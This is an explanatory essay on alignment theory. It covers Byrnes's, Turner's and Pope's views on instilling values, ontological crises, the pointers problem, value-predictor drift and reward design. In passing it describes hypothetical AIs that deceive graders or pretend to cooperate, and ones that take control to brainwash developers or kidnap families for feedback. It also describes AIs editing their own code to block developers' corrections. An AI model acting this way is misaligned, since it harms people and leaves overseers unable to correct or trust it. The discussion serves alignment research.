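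Even the diamond example may be less of a success than it seems. One reader said he knew nobody who values diamonds for their chemical structure, and that advertising had made them a symbol of wealth. If a man would happily swap his diamond for any stone his friends admired more, he values admiration, so his existence doesn't show how to build something that values diamonds. Evolution may have been able to target admiration.

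### Which targets the genome's methods can reach

Developers can do some things the genome can't, such as inspect a trained network, but they don't automatically have everything the genome relies on. Byrnes's explanation of the wish for admiration works only because people use much the same concepts for their own feelings as for other people's. A tree has no feelings, so this mechanism wouldn't help Turner's developer build an AI that values trees. Even to aim an AI at human happiness this way, developers would first have to give it internal signals that overlap with our feelings.

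In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists the targets he thinks developers could install in a brain-like AI, meaning a hypothetical AI that learns by methods similar to the brain's. The list includes simple or concrete concepts, things that an immediate signal can confirm, and things related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a goal such as "what people would want if they knew more".

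An easier target can be a poor substitute for the intended one. Suppose developers ask an AI for a plan to make future AIs safe, and its goal is for them to be pleased with the answer. The AI then has a reason to make the plan convincing, whether or not it would work. If its goal is for them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take control and brainwash them.

Cue-based targeting also needs normal early experience. Without it, a gosling can end up following a boot. Developers can control an AI's early experience much better than a goose can control her goslings', so they could exclude misleading cues. But they would also need to vary the training enough to separate the intended concept from everything that usually accompanies it, as the agents that ran past the coin showed.

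Even in people with ordinary childhoods, concern for others doesn't have a clear boundary. Byrnes thinks it reliably extends to family members and not to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI with similar social drives might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. This makes the first premise weaker than it looks, because although people reliably care about someone, they don't reliably care about everyone a developer would want an AI to care about.

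### When the concepts themselves change

Suppose a girl, Maya, loves her dog, Biscuit, and still does after learning that animals are made of cells. Turner thinks the genome can't detect this change in her concept of an animal, so it can't supply a special procedure for keeping her love attached to the right thing. What keeps it attached?

Peter de Blanc stated the general problem in 2011. Let *S* be the set of states in an agent's model of the world, and let *U*(*s*) be the value the agent gives to state *s*. The agent then adopts a better model with a different set of states, *T*. The function *U* has no values for the states in *T*, so the agent's goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. (An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.)

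One way to resolve it is to translate the new states into the old ones. Let *φ*(*s*|*t*) be the probability that the new state *t* corresponds to the old state *s*. The agent looks for the translation that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible, and gives each new state the value

*U*′(*t*) = Σ *φ*(*s*|*t*)*U*(*s*),

where the sum covers every *s* in *S*.

In Maya's old model, "Biscuit is alive" has a value of 1 and "Biscuit is dead" has a value of 0. Most arrangements of cells are easy to translate into these states. If the cells form a dog that barks, Biscuit is alive. But suppose Biscuit dies and a laboratory keeps some of her cells growing in a dish. The old model doesn't distinguish a living dog from living cells, so it offers little guidance on how to translate the dish. If the best translation gives each old state a probability of 0.5, the dish has half the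 value of a living Biscuit. Maya would probably find this absurd, but nothing in *U* rules it out.

Pope has a plausible explanation of why people rarely have this trouble. He thinks that a learning brain always has many overlapping ontologies, or ways of describing things, and uses different ones in different situations. Maya knows Biscuit as a bark behind the door, a smell on the sofa and a name that her brother shouts, so her love had to work across several descriptions long before she heard about cells. Learning about cells gave her another description without replacing the others. She rarely thinks of Biscuit as a heap of cells, because doing so is hardly ever useful.

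This explains ordinary cases better than hard ones. A person who has devoted his life to serving a god and then stops believing can't fall back on the older description, because he no longer thinks it refers to anything. Another critic of Turner and Pope argued that people only roughly preserve their values through such changes, and afterwards call whatever survived their true values. Before contraception, many people probably had no settled view on whether they valued sex, children or the two together.

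An AI could go through a change like Maya's when developers train it further. If the training leaves its old concept of a dog in place and adds finer ones underneath, an objective aimed at the old concept should survive. But training changes the same connections that hold the old concept, so the objective may end up connected to activity that no longer means "dog", and the AI could value dogs less even though it knows more about them.

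### Other people's concepts

A related difficulty, which Wentworth called the pointers problem in 2020, arises between two minds even if neither changes. People care about latent variables, which are things in their world models that they can't observe directly and must infer from what they see and hear.

Maya wants her dog Biscuit to be well, not just to believe that Biscuit is well. An AI that aimed only to make her believe this could send her old photographs of Biscuit looking happy while she is on holiday. To give her what she wants, the AI has to work out what her concepts refer to in the world. That is easy for a dog, but harder if she wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace, because the AI's world model may contain no ghosts.

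De Blanc's translation could also help here, with Maya's model as the old one and the AI's as the new one. But the AI would have to infer her model from what she says and does, so it could get the translation wrong even where a good one exists. Solving the pointers problem for Maya today also wouldn't be enough if she or the AI kept learning.

### Freezing a predictor or updating it

The simplest way to protect an objective is to stop it from changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want. When someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, their world model changes but their desires don't. A useful AI must keep learning about the world, but developers could prevent or limit changes to its desires.

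But a frozen readout can stop matching its concept as training continues. Suppose an AI's objective is a fixed direction in its internal activity, and anything it thinks about gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between the resulting activity and that direction. If the activity for "dog" starts out aligned with the direction, dogs score 1. If further training then turns that activity away by 10 degrees a month, dogs score 0.87 after three months, 0.5 after six and 0 after nine.

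The same difficulty came up with Byrnes's account of imprinting. A reader pointed out that parents go on loving a child who no longer looks like a baby, so whatever recognises "my child" must keep learning. Byrnes imagined a rule that would treat any match above 95% confidence as certain and train the predictor on it. He thought the rule might keep the predictor tracking its target or gradually lead it to respond to meaningless patterns.

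Applying a similar rule to dogs shows how the second outcome might happen. Suppose real dogs match the objective exactly, while robot dogs are 15 degrees away and cartoon dogs are 30 degrees away on the same side. For every real dog, the AI encounters nine robot dogs and 40 cartoon dogs. At each update, the direction moves to the average of everything that scores above 0.95.

| | Real dog | Robot dog | Cartoon dog |
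|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| After one update | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| After two updates | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Cartoon dogs are below the cut-off at first, but the robots shift the direction enough for cartoon dogs to pass it. After the second update, real dogs fall below the cut-off, and the AI stops learning from them.

An independent signal that marked real dogs would prevent this drift. But an AI that keeps learning from such a signal tends to learn the signal's mistakes too. Byrnes says that if the reward depends on people giving positive feedback, a capable enough AI could learn to get it by kidnapping their families. If developers stop the learning early, the AI will avoid some of these mistakes, but what it wants will depend on when they stopped and what it had experienced by then. It will also have to apply these fixed desires to situations it has never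 met. Byrnes sees problems with both options and has no neat solution.

People may use a compromise in which a predictor learns only at certain times. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers his wife a small bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens. He says he would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He attributes this to a compassion predictor that learns only when people are physically present. The predictor still makes the thought of suffering aliens unpleasant, because the absence of any alien in front of him doesn't teach it to stop. This fits the learning switch in his account of praise. But a guess about one's own behaviour in an impossible situation is weak evidence about how the brain works, and many people do seem to become indifferent to suffering far away.

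A sufficiently capable AI might decide for itself whether its desires change, rather than leaving that choice to its developers. Some people never try cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. An AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own code to keep them from changing. This would help if its desires were already right, but otherwise it would prevent the developers from correcting them.

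Byrnes thinks such an AI would be unlikely to redefine its target on purpose. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he imagines a person who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up. This person wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by his current values. This argument seems right about deliberate changes, but it doesn't apply to gradual, unplanned ones, such as the drift from real dogs to cartoons.

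### Designing rewards for a brain-like AI

Since late 2025, Byrnes has worked mainly on how to apply his ideas about human drives to AI. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) criticises reinforcement learning textbooks for spending hundreds of pages on how to maximise a reward and only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. If developers penalise an AI for lying, the penalty applies only when they catch the lie, so in effect it penalises getting caught.

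In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on actions and the state of the outside world. He thinks such rewards will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do harm. Human social drives, such as the one behind pride, also respond to what a person is thinking. But rewarding thoughts isn't enough by itself, since curiosity is also a reward for something inside the mind, and Byrnes thinks it makes the problem worse.

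In his later notes, Byrnes considers what would happen if developers gave an AI the two kinder social drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and left out spite. Sympathy Reward alone might lead the AI to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, since it would want people to feel pleasure. He hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes.

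He isn't sure that this pride would last in an AI far more powerful than any human. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught, but a very capable AI might know that nobody could catch it. On the other hand, people can take pride in how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone. Turner and Pope faced a similar objection, that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly equal power. One of their supporters replied that many parents love children who have almost no power over them. This is a fair counterexample, but parental love may depend on drives that evolved specifically for children, and developers would need to build an equivalent drive toward humans in general.

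### How far this applies to language models

Byrnes thinks aligning the brain-like AI he has in mind is different from aligning today's language models, and much harder. Language models get many of their concepts and habits from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. But he says his argument about behaviourist rewards would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

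A reader replied that his ideas are already relevant, because reinforcement learning plays a growing role in training language models and selects which behaviours they show. Some developers write down principles and have a second language model use them to compute the reward. This avoids much of the genome's problem, since the second model has already learned what "honest" means and doesn't need a crude cue such as a smile. The problem with lying remains, because a grader that sees only the finished answer can penalise only the lies it detects.

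Rewards from probes come closer to the human case because they use a model's internal activity. But the frozen copy that Goodfire's probes read can't learn concepts that the trained model acquires later. If developers trained the model for much longer, they would eventually have to update the copy and check that its probes still measured the same thing.
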